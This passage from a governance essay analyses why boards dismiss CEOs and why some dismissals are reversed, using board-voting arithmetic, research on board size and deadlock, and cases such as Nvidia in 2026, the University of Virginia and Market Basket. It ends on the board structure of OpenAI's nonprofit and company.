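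Boards were less likely to dismiss CEOs with higher employee approval, according to the University of Washington's *Employee approval can make or break CEOs, UW research shows* (2023). The relationship was stronger when the company was doing well financially, when stock analysts were more positive, and when the CEO had less power relative to the board. Bruce Avolio, one of the researchers, also interviewed about 20 members of major boards. Many knew of Glassdoor, and some said they were regularly briefed on such data.

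Abdulsalam, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Boards Reward and Punish CEOs Based on Employee Satisfaction Ratings?*, estimated the size of a similar effect. They used Glassdoor ratings of the company as a whole, which also depend on pay, colleagues and immediate supervisors. They studied a larger sample of 1,189 companies from 2008 to 2018 and took dismissals from Gentry and colleagues' data. A fall of one standard deviation in ratings, about 0.45 points on a five-point scale, was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of dismissal, an increase of 40% on the average of 3.8%. A fall of one standard deviation in both return on assets and share returns was associated with a rise of 1.8 points.

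Companies received their first Glassdoor reviews at different times, which allowed a further test. Relative to boards in the comparison group, boards became more likely to dismiss the CEO if their company's first reviews were below its industry's average, and less likely if they were above it. The timing of first reviews seems unrelated to how companies treated their staff, but the content of the reviews probably was related. A company whose management was getting worse could have received bad reviews and then fired its CEO even if no director had read them.

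If directors do respond to ratings, they may be learning about the CEO's quality or worrying about what the staff will do. Wang and colleagues' argument allows for both. Employees carry out the CEO's strategy, see things that outsiders do not, and depend on the strategy's success for their jobs (Strategic Management Society). A board that removes a popular CEO may also upset the people it relies on.

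The conditions under which ratings matter more do not settle the question. Avolio argues that a board already knows there is a problem when a company does badly, but can learn something less obvious from low approval at a successful company. That fits the first explanation, though a successful company also has more to lose if its staff leave. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a stronger effect in industries with high labour costs per employee, where skilled staff matter most. Departures would do more damage there, but skilled staff may also be better judges of a CEO. The effect was more than twice as strong at the 25 companies *Fortune* ranks as most admired, which suggests that publicity contributes, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

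Ratings are poorly suited to making threats, however, because reviewers are anonymous and generally do not know that the board is considering a dismissal. Most of the Glassdoor results are therefore more naturally explained by the information that ratings give the board. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about organised threats to resign, such as the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023. Employees who sign such a threat may admire the CEO, but they may also be protecting their shares or following their colleagues.

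Staff support can save a CEO either by reassuring directors, who then change their minds, or by making them fear resignations. In the second case, the directors still want a new CEO and may try again to replace the current one when the risk of resignations has passed.

### What an executive's support is worth to directors

The earlier example of five doubting directors can show how much depends on one executive. All five stayed silent because each faced an expected penalty of $80,000 if the CEO survived, and none was sure enough of a majority to risk it.

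Suppose a respected executive is willing to take over, and the directors think there is a 30% chance that this person would be a bad CEO, compared with 50% for an unknown replacement. Or suppose the executive gives all five directors evidence as informative as the weak results in the earlier example. Or suppose the executive and other staff threaten to leave if the board removes the CEO, which would reduce the value of a removal to each director by $15,000.

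| What the executive does | Value of removal to each director | Certainty of a majority needed | Certainty held | Do they speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of it | $20,000 | 80% | 75% | No |
| Agrees to take over | $40,000 | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Provides evidence | $28,000 | 74% | 79% | Yes |
| Provides evidence and agrees to take over | $48,000 | 63% | 79% | Yes |
| Provides evidence, then threatens to leave | $13,000 | 86% | 79% | No |

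Either kind of help is enough to make the five directors speak. If the executive provides both and then turns down the job, the directors still have the evidence and go ahead, with less margin. But if the executive sides with the CEO and the staff follow, the directors fall silent again, although their opinion of the CEO is as low as before. The example also favors the directors by assuming that the evidence remains as convincing after the person who supplied it changes sides, which is probably true of a document but might not be true of an executive's word.

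Directors can also lose this support after a vote, when the only CEO they can go back to is the one they have just dismissed. A second candidate, preferably from outside the company, makes them less dependent on any one executive.

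## Board size, tied votes and the effect of one director switching

An executive who sides with the chief executive can silence several directors at once. On a small board, one director who changes sides can weaken the opposition just as much, because a majority against the chief executive often has no votes to spare.

### Votes to spare

Suppose the CEO sits on a board of six and has one ally. Removal takes four votes if everyone attends, so all four of the other directors have to agree. If each independently agrees with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

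Suppose a ten-member board includes the CEO and two allies. Removal takes six votes, so it can succeed even if one of the other seven directors refuses. If each of the seven joins independently with probability 0.8, the chance that at least six join is 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷, or 58%.

The larger board is more likely to remove the CEO only because it can lose one director's vote and still have a majority. If the CEO had three allies on the board of ten, all six remaining directors would have to vote for removal, and the chance would fall to 26%. Adding a seventh director to the smaller board, as likely to vote for removal as the other four, would raise its chance from 41% to 74%, because a board of seven also needs only four votes.

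A majority can also break up before the vote. Suppose each director who has joined it has a 10% chance of switching to the CEO's side. On the board of six, the majority survives only if all four directors stay, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 66%. On the board of ten, the chance is 85% if seven directors joined, since one can still leave, but 53% if only six joined, which is more common.

| | Board of six | Board of ten |
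|---|---|---|
| Directors who might join | 4 | 7 |
| Votes needed | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that a majority forms | 41% | 58% |
| Chance that it then survives | 66% | 65% on average |
| Chance of both | 27% | 37% |

In this example, the larger board is better at assembling a majority but no better at keeping one.

Voting rules can matter as much as numbers. A tie leaves the CEO in office, so on an even-numbered board the opponents have to win by at least two votes. If the company's rules gave one of the four opponents on the board of six a casting vote, a 3–3 tie would be enough to remove the CEO, and the chance of doing so would rise from 41% to 72%. Requiring a two-thirds majority for dismissal would change nothing on the board of six. On the board of ten, all seven opponents would have to vote for dismissal, and the chance would fall from 58% to 21%.

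Whether a wavering director abstains or stays away also matters, because the motion needs a majority of the directors present. On the board of six, the other three opponents do not have a majority if the fourth attends but abstains, but they do if the fourth is absent, because they are then three of five.

### Directors who influence each other

Real directors see the same results, hear the same complaints and talk to each other, so they tend to join or refuse together rather than independently. This makes a majority more likely when nearly everyone has to agree.

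Suppose the evidence against the CEO is strong half the time and weak the other half, and each director joins with a probability of 0.95 when it is strong and 0.65 when it is weak. The average probability is still 0.8, but the chance of a majority rises from 41% to 50% on the board of six, and only from 58% to 59% on the board of ten. If all the directors always made the same choice, the chance would be 80% on both boards.

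A director's risk and bargaining power also depend on when they join the effort to dismiss the CEO. If dismissal takes four votes, the first director to speak bears the full risk that the CEO survives, while the fourth knows that joining will decide the outcome. The fourth can also ask for something in return, such as a say in choosing the successor, because the other three cannot dismiss the CEO without that vote.

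Having a vote to spare can also put a removal at risk. On the board of ten, where one vote is dispensable, a director who dislikes confrontation may be tempted to leave the job to colleagues, but the removal fails if two directors do this. The temptation is weaker on the board of six because every opponent of the chief executive knows that nobody else can supply the missing vote.

Figures that assume directors switch independently are also misleading when directors switch together. If the four opponents either all hold firm or all give way, with a 10% chance of giving way, they keep their majority 90% of the time instead of 66%. But when they give way, all four votes are lost, so a spare vote would not have saved the majority.

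### Switching before the vote and after it

A director who switches before the vote can block a removal. Once the CEO has been removed, reinstatement requires a new majority. The table assumes that the dismissed CEO keeps a board seat, that everyone attends, and that the directors who opposed the removal also support reinstatement.

| Board | Vote for and against removal | Switches that block it beforehand | Switches that reverse it afterwards |
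|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 4–2 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven | 4–3 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven | 5–2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten | 6–4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten | 7–3 | 2 | 3 |

On an even-numbered board, a tied vote is not enough to remove the CEO or to reverse a removal. If each of the four opponents on the board of six has an independent 10% chance of switching sides, the removal has a 34% chance of failing, because one switch before the vote is enough to produce a tie. Reversing the removal afterwards would take at least two switches, which have a 5% chance of happening.

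After a vote, the same pressure can reach all of the directors. If investors or staff react so strongly that each of the four has a 50% chance of switching, the chance of reversal rises to 69%. A single switch leaves the board tied 3–3, so neither side can bring back the old CEO or appoint a permanent successor over the other's objections.

### Evidence on board size

Researchers have mostly studied how board size relates to company performance. Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, examined 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. Those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Their CEOs also had stronger incentives from both their pay and the threat of dismissal. NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success* (2014)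 quotes a newspaper account of Yermack's view that this threat declines significantly as boards grow.

According to MBA Depot's *Are Large Boards Poor Monitors?*, a study by Faleye found that large boards were less likely to replace the CEO and, when they did, less likely to choose an outsider. Share prices rose when companies announced smaller boards.

These are correlations, and companies choose the size of their boards. A company in trouble may add directors, for example, which would make large boards look harmful. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) studies German companies, where the law sets a minimum board size. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives who run the company. Since 1976, the law has required this board to have at least 12 members in companies with between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and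 at least 16 in companies with more than 10,000.

Jenter and colleagues compared companies just below and just above the 10,000 threshold between 1987 and 2016. Companies above it had a return on assets two to three percentage points lower and a Tobin's Q about 0.20 lower. The study found no significant drop at eight other thresholds where the required board size did not change. They also found that when the law was introduced in 1976, return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points at the affected companies relative to others.

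Companies with the larger boards also had lower profit margins and made worse acquisitions. But Jenter and colleagues found no evidence that these boards replaced fewer CEOs, or that CEO turnover became less sensitive to performance. Two of their four estimates of the effect on turnover were positive, two were negative, and none was statistically significant. The main sample had only 67 companies, and even fewer had CEO data, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

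The claim that small boards dismiss CEOs more readily therefore rests mainly on correlations, and the Israeli minutes are some evidence against it, since boards there went against the CEO more often when more directors attended. The German result is also weak evidence about very small boards, because it compares boards of 12 with boards of 16. Employees' representatives hold half the seats on those boards, and the chair, usually from the shareholders' side, has a second vote to break ties. An American board of six normally has neither feature.

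One clear advantage of a small board is that its members need fewer conversations to sound each other out. One opponent on the board of six has to approach three colleagues, while one on the board of ten has to approach six. If each conversation has a 10% chance of reaching the CEO, the CEO finds out 27% of the time on the smaller board and 47% of the time on the larger one. If a leak always ended the attempt, the larger board's spare vote would give it almost no advantage, because the chance of assembling a majority would fall from 41% to about 30% on the smaller board and from 58% to about 31% on the larger one.

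### Deadlock over the successor

A board can also fail to act when every director agrees that the CEO should go. Donaldson and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues, and 30% reported a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Most American states have laws on deadlocked companies, and these laws often let a court dissolve the company.

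In Donaldson and colleagues' model of deadlock, directors vote twice, each time choosing between the current CEO and one alternative candidate, and a tie keeps the current CEO. All the directors value a candidate's quality, but each also favours a particular kind of candidate, such as an insider or someone known for selling off weak divisions. This preference may be selfish, or the director may sincerely believe that such a person would do better.

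On what the model calls a diverse board, no majority favours the same kind of candidate. At the second vote, most directors have no special preference for either person, so the board chooses the better one. A director who hopes to install a favourite at that point therefore wants the CEO in office to be easy to beat. The directors keep a CEO they all consider worse than the available candidate if

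p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2.

Here v₀ is the quality of the current CEO and v₁ is the quality of the candidate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable b is the extra value a director gets from a favourite, p is the chance that a favourite is available at the second vote, and δ is the weight the director gives to the second period relative to the first.

Suppose the CEO's quality is 0.2 and the candidate's is 0.6. Future candidates are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so a director's favourite would have an 80% chance of beating the present CEO but a 40% chance of beating the candidate. If b is 4, p is 0.3 and δ is 2, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.9, so the directors vote to keep the bad CEO. If b were 2, the left side would be 0.6 and they would appoint the candidate.

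The same reasoning can lead a board to replace a good CEO with a worse one, which Donaldson and colleagues call anti-deadlock. If the numbers were reversed, with the present CEO's quality at 0.6 and the candidate's at 0.2, the directors would make the change. This could explain why some boards dismiss a CEO before they have found a permanent successor, since a weak interim is easy to replace later.

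Honest discussion would not help these directors, since they already agree about the CEO. Caring less about the future would change how they act. In the example, deadlock becomes impossible if they give the second period less than about 83% of the weight they give the first, so directors who will soon leave the board may be easier to persuade. Deadlock also disappears if a majority of the board favours the same kind of candidate, although that majority may then choose people who suit it better than they suit the company. In the model, shareholders do better with a diverse board when directors' preferences are weak, and with an aligned board when those preferences are strong.

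Donaldson and colleagues use Uber as an example. In the summer of 2017, its eight directors spent months looking for a new CEO. Some people argued that Travis Kalanick, the former CEO and still a director, wanted a weak successor so that he would have a better chance of returning. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew and described the board as too fractured. In Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*, Giorgia Piacentino, one of the model's creators, says it seemed that everyone preferred any of the alternatives to having no CEO.

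Uber illustrates the model but does not test it, because directors who simply disagreed about the candidates would have caused the same delay. The model also leaves out deals between directors. At Allegro, the interim CEO was one of the four opponents, so they avoided a dispute over the immediate successor. Directors who cannot agree on a permanent CEO may still agree on a temporary one, though in the model each of them has a reason to prefer someone weak.

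### Startup boards and the deciding vote

Startups often have boards as small as those in the examples, and their directors openly represent different interests. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced the boards of 7,780 American startups financed by venture capital between 2002 and 2017. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two represented investors, 1.7 were executives (often founders) and 0.8 were independent of both.

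Control usually passes from founders to investors in stages. After the first round of financing, executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and neither side controlled the rest. After the second round, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who held the deciding vote when the two sides disagreed. By the fourth round, investors controlled about 62% of boards. The founders' shrinking ownership explained only part of this change.

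On a board of two executives, two investors and one independent director, the investors need only the independent director's vote to dismiss a founder-CEO. The founder stays if that director changes sides before the vote, and can return if the director does so afterwards. At Allegro, which also had five directors, the investors' two directors won over both outside directors, which gave them one more vote than they needed.

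Ewens and Malenko argue that independent directors join startup boards mainly as mediators. If the first investors included a firm with a record of replacing CEOs, the board was 19% more likely to have an independent director with the deciding vote. It was less likely to have one if an investor had backed the same founder or CEO before. Early independent directors had often founded companies themselves, which may make them more sympathetic to a founder.

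*Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman, 2008) models a dispute between a founder and an investor. Each proposes a course of action, and the independent director has to choose one of the two. If both sides know what the director prefers, both propose exactly that, because a more extreme proposal would lose.

Suppose the options run from 0, where the founder keeps all authority, to 1, where the founder leaves at once. If the founder and the investor know that the independent director prefers 0.6, which might mean hiring a new CEO and putting the founder in charge of products, they both propose 0.6. If the director's preference is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, then in Broughman's example the founder proposes 0.25, the investor proposes 0.75, and each wins half the time. Both would have been slightly better off agreeing on 0.5. An independent director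 with predictable views therefore makes a compromise more likely, but only if one is available. When the only choice is to keep or dismiss the CEO, the director decides.

Broughman also reports that founders and investors must usually both approve the independent director. This gives each side some protection against a director who would always support the other, but it cannot prevent the director from changing sides later.

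Founders of more recent startups have been in a stronger position. After the second funding round, investors controlled about 60% of boards at startups that first raised money in 2003, compared with about 25% at those that started in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this to a growing supply of capital, which lets founders bargain for better terms. Cheaper technology also seems to have helped. After Amazon introduced cloud computing in 2006, startups in the industries that benefited most needed less money at first, and investors became less likely to control their boards.

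### When a board majority is not enough

Startup investors often have contractual rights to veto a sale or a large investment. Ewens and Malenko point out that these vetoes do not let investors initiate decisions, including replacing the CEO, which is why board seats are so valuable. A shareholder who can remove directors has more power than a veto provides, because they can change who holds those seats.

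Super-voting shares can give a founder this power with a fairly small stake. Suppose a founder owns 12% of a company's shares, each carrying ten votes, while all other shares carry one. For every 100 shares, the founder has 120 votes and everyone else has 88, so the founder controls 58% of the vote. With ten votes a share, any stake above about 9% gives the founder a majority.

If four directors on a board of six dismiss this founder, the founder may be able to remove all four without waiting for a meeting, because Delaware's default rules let shareholders act by written consent. The founder can then fill the seats with supporters, who vote to reinstate the founder.

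When a founder CEO controls the shareholders' vote, directors can win a board vote to remove the CEO and still lose their seats, and the removal may achieve nothing. Directors might therefore not act even if they all agree that the CEO should go.

Several arrangements can limit a founder's power to override the board:

- The charter may forbid written consent, which forces the founder to wait for a shareholders' meeting.
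- Directors may serve staggered terms, so that without cause for removal, replacing a majority takes at least two annual elections.
- Particular investors may have the right to elect certain directors. Usually only those investors can remove them without cause, whatever share of the total vote the founder has.

Even a short delay can give the board time to appoint a successor and explain its decision to staff and investors.

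The power to remove directors can also work against a CEO. A parent company or large investor with this power can replace enough directors to dismiss a CEO whom the whole board supports. The threat alone may be enough, because directors who expect to lose their seats have little reason to defend the CEO.

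## Dismissals that boards reversed

A founder with enough votes can undo a dismissal by replacing the directors. People without votes can also get one undone by pressuring the directors to reverse it. Employees can threaten to leave, customers can shop elsewhere, investors can sell, and a government can support one side. Few of them can act before the announcement, because directors usually keep their plans secret. The directors who voted for the dismissal may therefore face much more pressure in the days after the vote than in the weeks before it.

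Quick reversals seem to be very rare. Gentry and colleagues counted just over 1,000 dismissals at S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2018. If boards had reversed even 1% of them within weeks, those years alone would have produced about ten prominent cases. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026) cites as precedents Steve Jobs, who returned to Apple after 12 years, and Sam Altman, who returned to OpenAI within days in 2023.

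No systematic study of quick reversals appears to exist. Research on "boomerang" CEOs, who return to a company they once led, mainly concerns people who were away for years. A data set that records each company's CEO once a year would miss a departure reversed within two weeks.

### Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in 1993 and had been its only CEO. On Sunday, November 8, 2026, he admitted to a relationship with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Hanson (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia future in limbo amid reported second affair* that the board opened an inquiry the same day and said it had confidence in him. Two days later the independent directors hired a law firm to investigate. On November 11 newspapers reported that Huang had a second relationship, with an executive who reported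 to him, and that the board was preparing to push him out. He resigned that day as CEO and as a director.

Nvidia announced the resignation on November 12. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim CEO, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. The board began searching for a permanent CEO.

Formally, this was a resignation. The directors' only recorded decision was to accept it, which they did unanimously, and they thanked Huang in a statement for his "immeasurable contributions". But King (2026), in *Nvidia’s Huang Ousted by Board in Move That Roils AI Economy*, called it an ouster, and Tian and co-authors write that Huang stepped down under pressure from the board. Parrino's rules would classify the exit as forced, because press reports of pressure are enough.

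Several days later, on an earnings call on November 17, Jones told investors that the board had acted because Huang's personal behaviour was inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He added that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (quoted in Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). The next day he told employees that directors had also acted over a "lack of candor".

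By then the board was under pressure to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares had fallen by as much as 14% on the day of the announcement before recovering to a loss of 7.5%, or more than $300 billion, and they fell sharply again the following week. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) puts the total loss from the shares' peak at more than $2.5 trillion. A petition for Huang's return gathered over 180,000 signatures. Thousands of Nvidia employees also campaigned for it, as did Elon Musk, Epic Games founder Tim Sweeney and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, according to The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia*. Huang also appealed publicly to the board.

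Huang later testified that he spoke twice with President Trump and once with Vice President Vance between his resignation and his return. Vance offered the directors access to the administration, which was willing to assure them that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump called publicly for Huang's return on Sunday, November 22, and joined a board meeting by phone to argue for it. The directors settled the matter that afternoon and told Nvidia's top executives only at the last minute, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026).

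On November 23 Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as CEO and director. He had been gone for 12 days counting from his resignation, or 11 from the announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the shares were up about 34% by midday. The S&P 500 rose 5%.

A 34% rise reverses a fall of about 25%, so investors evidently valued the news very highly. Some of that value may have come from the end of the uncertainty and the government's public support, as well as Huang's abilities. The rise still contrasts sharply with Graham and colleagues' finding that share prices did better after the sudden deaths of powerful CEOs than after those of other CEOs.

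### Whether the directors changed their minds

With Huang off the board, his return needed six votes if all ten directors attended. All ten voted for it. Some may have disagreed in private, since directors on the losing side often join a majority once it has formed, but at least six who had accepted his resignation now wanted him back or were willing to vote for his return.

The board said in its statement that it had changed its mind because the directors were satisfied about Huang's candour after a series of meetings with him, and because the government's input had made them confident about national security. The second reason seems plausible, since the government has intelligence that directors do not and could have told them something new. Trump also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

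It is harder to see how the directors could have settled the question of candour in the five days after the earnings call, since their own investigators had not finished. Trump's account also suggests that the board responded more to pressure than to information. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," he told CNBC, as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026).

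Pressure on a board can also give it a legitimate reason to reconsider, as when the share price shows that investors value the CEO far more than directors assumed. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports a similar argument from Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, who said that the board's job is to generate long-term value for shareholders and that the market's reaction suggested the board had served them well. However, the market reacted after the decision, and a share price is little evidence of whether a CEO will be honest with the board in future.

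Most of the published criticism concerns the directors' independence. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), called it "crazy" to give in to pressure and said shareholders should demand a new board. Linda Ford, who heads a professional body for governance specialists, was more sympathetic. She told Forlini and Kahn that the board lacked a succession plan and that boards struggle to stand firm when so much depends on a single leader. The lack of a succession plan seems the most useful criticism, because the board could have made one in the years before the crisis.

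The directors kept some of their gains. Jones remained chair, the investigation continued, and a new committee of independent directors now oversees export controls. The board also created the post of chief compliance officer, but then had the holder report partly to Huang, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026).

The dispute continued after the reversal. On December 3 senators questioned Huang harshly about smuggled chips and his reinstatement, and some talked of subpoenaing the directors. The next day Nvidia said it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report because of material weaknesses in its internal controls. The same day, an investor sued the directors in Delaware for rehiring Huang before their investigation was complete. The complaint alleges that Huang had lied to the board for a year and that at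 least half of its members cannot act independently of him, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026).

Experts disagreed about what the board would do next. John Busenbark, who has studied directors' political differences with new CEOs, thought a second dismissal was the most likely outcome, although it would mean repudiating a decision made days before. Bill Birmingham, an investment analyst, thought a second dismissal was very unlikely before the investigators deliver their report. Shareholders vote on the directors in June.

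### The University of Virginia in 2012

Virginia's governor appoints the members of the University of Virginia's governing board. In June 2012 the board's head, Helen Dragas, sounded out the other members individually and concluded that nearly all of them would support replacing the university's president, Teresa Sullivan. Dragas and the board's deputy head then asked Sullivan to resign. The university announced her departure on June 10, although the full board had not met to debate it.

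Dragas cited a philosophical difference over how fast the university should change. Few people on campus found this convincing. The faculty senate declared no confidence in the board, students and staff held rallies, and some donors objected. On June 19 the board appointed Carl Zeithaml, the dean of the commerce school, as interim president, and the board's deputy head resigned. Within days Zeithaml stepped back from the role. The governor, Bob McDonnell, then warned that he would ask every board member to resign unless the board settled the matter at its next meeting. On June 26, 16 days after the announcement, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan, who stayed until 2018.

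The majority may have been fragile because Dragas secured each member's support in private. The members had not heard what the others thought or how strongly they felt. If they had discussed Sullivan together, they would have known the group's reasons as well as their own, and would have been better able to defend the decision when a few thousand people asked them to explain it.

This case is a useful comparison for nonprofits because the university had no share price to fall. Its staff and donors could still seriously damage it, and one official could threaten all the board members at once.

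### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Market Basket is a New England supermarket chain owned by the Demoulas family. In June 2014 a board controlled by one branch of the family dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to another. Two outside executives were already in place as joint chief executives. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, store staff protested, and customers boycotted the half-empty shops. In late August the branch that controlled the board agreed to sell its shares to Demoulas's side for about $1.5 billion, and he returned.

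The shareholders behind the directors sold the company, although the directors themselves did not, strictly speaking, reverse this dismissal. The sale is a more reliable sign that the shareholders yielded than any vote would be. The walkout was also costly because drivers took part, and a supermarket that has to sell fresh food within days cannot wait long for them to come back.

Demoulas later fell out with a new board. According to a law firm's case note republished by Mondaq, the directors complained that he resisted their oversight, limited their access to information, rejected their authority over succession and gave employees about $15 million in bonuses without telling the board. They also heard that managers linked to him were organising a possible repeat of the 2014 walkout. The board suspended him in May 2025. He responded, through intermediaries, with a social media campaign against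 the outside directors and his sisters, and the board dismissed him in September.

Demoulas challenged the decision in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which upheld it in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* on April 20, 2026. The court applied the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess independent directors unless the challenger shows bad faith or a lack of care. It made several points that matter to a board with a popular or successful CEO:

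- Good financial results do not protect a CEO from dismissal, and a breakdown in relations with the board can justify one.
- Directors may listen to large shareholders as long as they make their own decision.
- Directors may act on a credible risk, such as a threatened walkout, before it does any harm.
- A CEO who sits on the board has no special right to advance notice of a dismissal. The relevant question is whether the directors actively misled the CEO.

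The last point supports the approach of Allegro's directors, who kept their plans from the CEO until a regular meeting. Even if a court upholds a dismissal that the CEO has challenged, employees can still refuse to work. Demoulas's second removal held mainly because staff and customers did not repeat what they had done in 2014, and because his sisters, who together owned most of the shares, supported the board.

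The three-month suspension probably helped as well, because it gave the directors a chance to see how people would react before making a decision that would be embarrassing to reverse. But it also gave their opponents time to organise, so suspension is risky for a board that expects a strong reaction.

### When a removal holds

| Case | Who took over | Who could impose costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
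| University of Virginia, 2012 | A dean, nine days later, who soon stepped back | Faculty, donors, the governor | President back after 16 days |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Two outsiders, already in place | Staff and customers | CEO back after about two months |
| Market Basket, 2025 | The chief financial officer, as interim | Staff and customers, who mostly did not | Removal held |
| Nvidia, 2026 | The chief financial officer, as interim | Investors, staff, the US government | CEO back after 12 days |

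A ready successor should make it easier for a board to stand by a dismissal. Suppose the directors think removing the CEO is worth $40 million to the company in the long run, and that protests cost it $5 million a week until a permanent successor is in place. If the search will take 12 weeks, the protests will cost $60 million, and the directors do better to bring the CEO back. But the board can't recover sales already lost, so only future losses should affect its decision. If the directors hold out for more than four weeks, the remaining cost is below $40 million and they no longer have a reason to give in. Protesters therefore need to win early, and a board with a successor ready to start may face almost no cost.

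A falling share price is different because it can recover if the CEO returns. While the price stayed low, Nvidia's directors could expect to regain much of the loss by reinstating the CEO. Waiting would not have changed that unless a successor won investors over.

The successor explanation only partly fits the cases. Market Basket had replacements in place in 2014, but the removal failed. In 2025 it had only an interim chief executive, as Nvidia did, and the removal held. A successor can reassure people worried about who will run the company, but Market Basket's drivers wanted a particular person back, so no replacement could have satisfied them.

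A public explanation seems to help less than one might expect. The University of Virginia's explanation was vague, and Nvidia's came late, after a statement that only praised Huang. The pressure on Nvidia continued even after its chair gave specific reasons. Market Basket's directors had documented their concerns over a long period, which clearly helped them in court, but whether it persuaded any shoppers is unknown.

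The strongest common element may be the attitude of whoever has power over the directors. The governor could threaten to replace the University of Virginia's board. Market Basket's majority shareholders yielded in 2014 but not in 2025. Nvidia's shareholders could not vote until June. The president had no vote at Nvidia, but the government regulates where the company may sell its chips.

Directors who give in without changing their minds still have their original reasons for wanting a new CEO. Nvidia's directors may be an example, since their investigators could still give them grounds to act again. Market Basket's second dismissal is not, because a different board made it.

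All of this rests on four episodes, three of which are well known because the leader came back. Tian and co-authors list several CEOs who lost their jobs over misconduct and never returned, including Mark Hurd at HP and Harry Stonecipher at Boeing. Nobody seems to have collected the dismissals that held despite serious protests, so how often protest works is unknown. Even a feature that every reversal shares may predict very little. If boards had no successor ready in 400 of every 1,000 dismissals, and reversed three of those 400 but none of the other 600, a board without a successor would still have less than a 1% chance of having to take its CEO back.

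## What the research predicts for the boards of AI laboratories

OpenAI's board reversed a dismissal in November 2023 even faster than Nvidia's did three years later. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their rules on who chooses their directors, and few listed companies have rules like theirs. How far the findings about ordinary boards apply to them depends a good deal on those rules.

### OpenAI's two boards

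OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company, OpenAI Group. Since October 2025 the company has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the company and that an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that it can appoint and remove every company director. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its own directors choose their successors.

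Most directors sit on both boards, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, chairs both. David Vélez, who founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who heads the American bank BNY, joined both in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads their appointment as a sign that OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, possibly in 2027.

Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, joined the board on September 9, 2026 and serves on the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the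 OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

At the end of 2025 the other directors, all on both boards, were:

- Altman
- Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency
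- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer

If no director has left since, the Foundation has 11 directors and the company has nine. Only Altman and D'Angelo were on OpenAI's board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is therefore 9/11 (0.82) at the Foundation and 7/9 (0.78) at the company. The average in Coles and colleagues' data is 0.47.

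If simple majorities decide on both boards, the two Foundation-only seats slightly reduce the number of shared directors needed to remove Altman. Five of the nine directors on the company's board could dismiss him. A majority of the Foundation's board, six of 11, could also replace company directors until the company's board dismissed him. If Kolter and Christiano both supported this, they would need only four of the nine shared directors. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker quotes, doubts that the shared directors can keep their distance from the business, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

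### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

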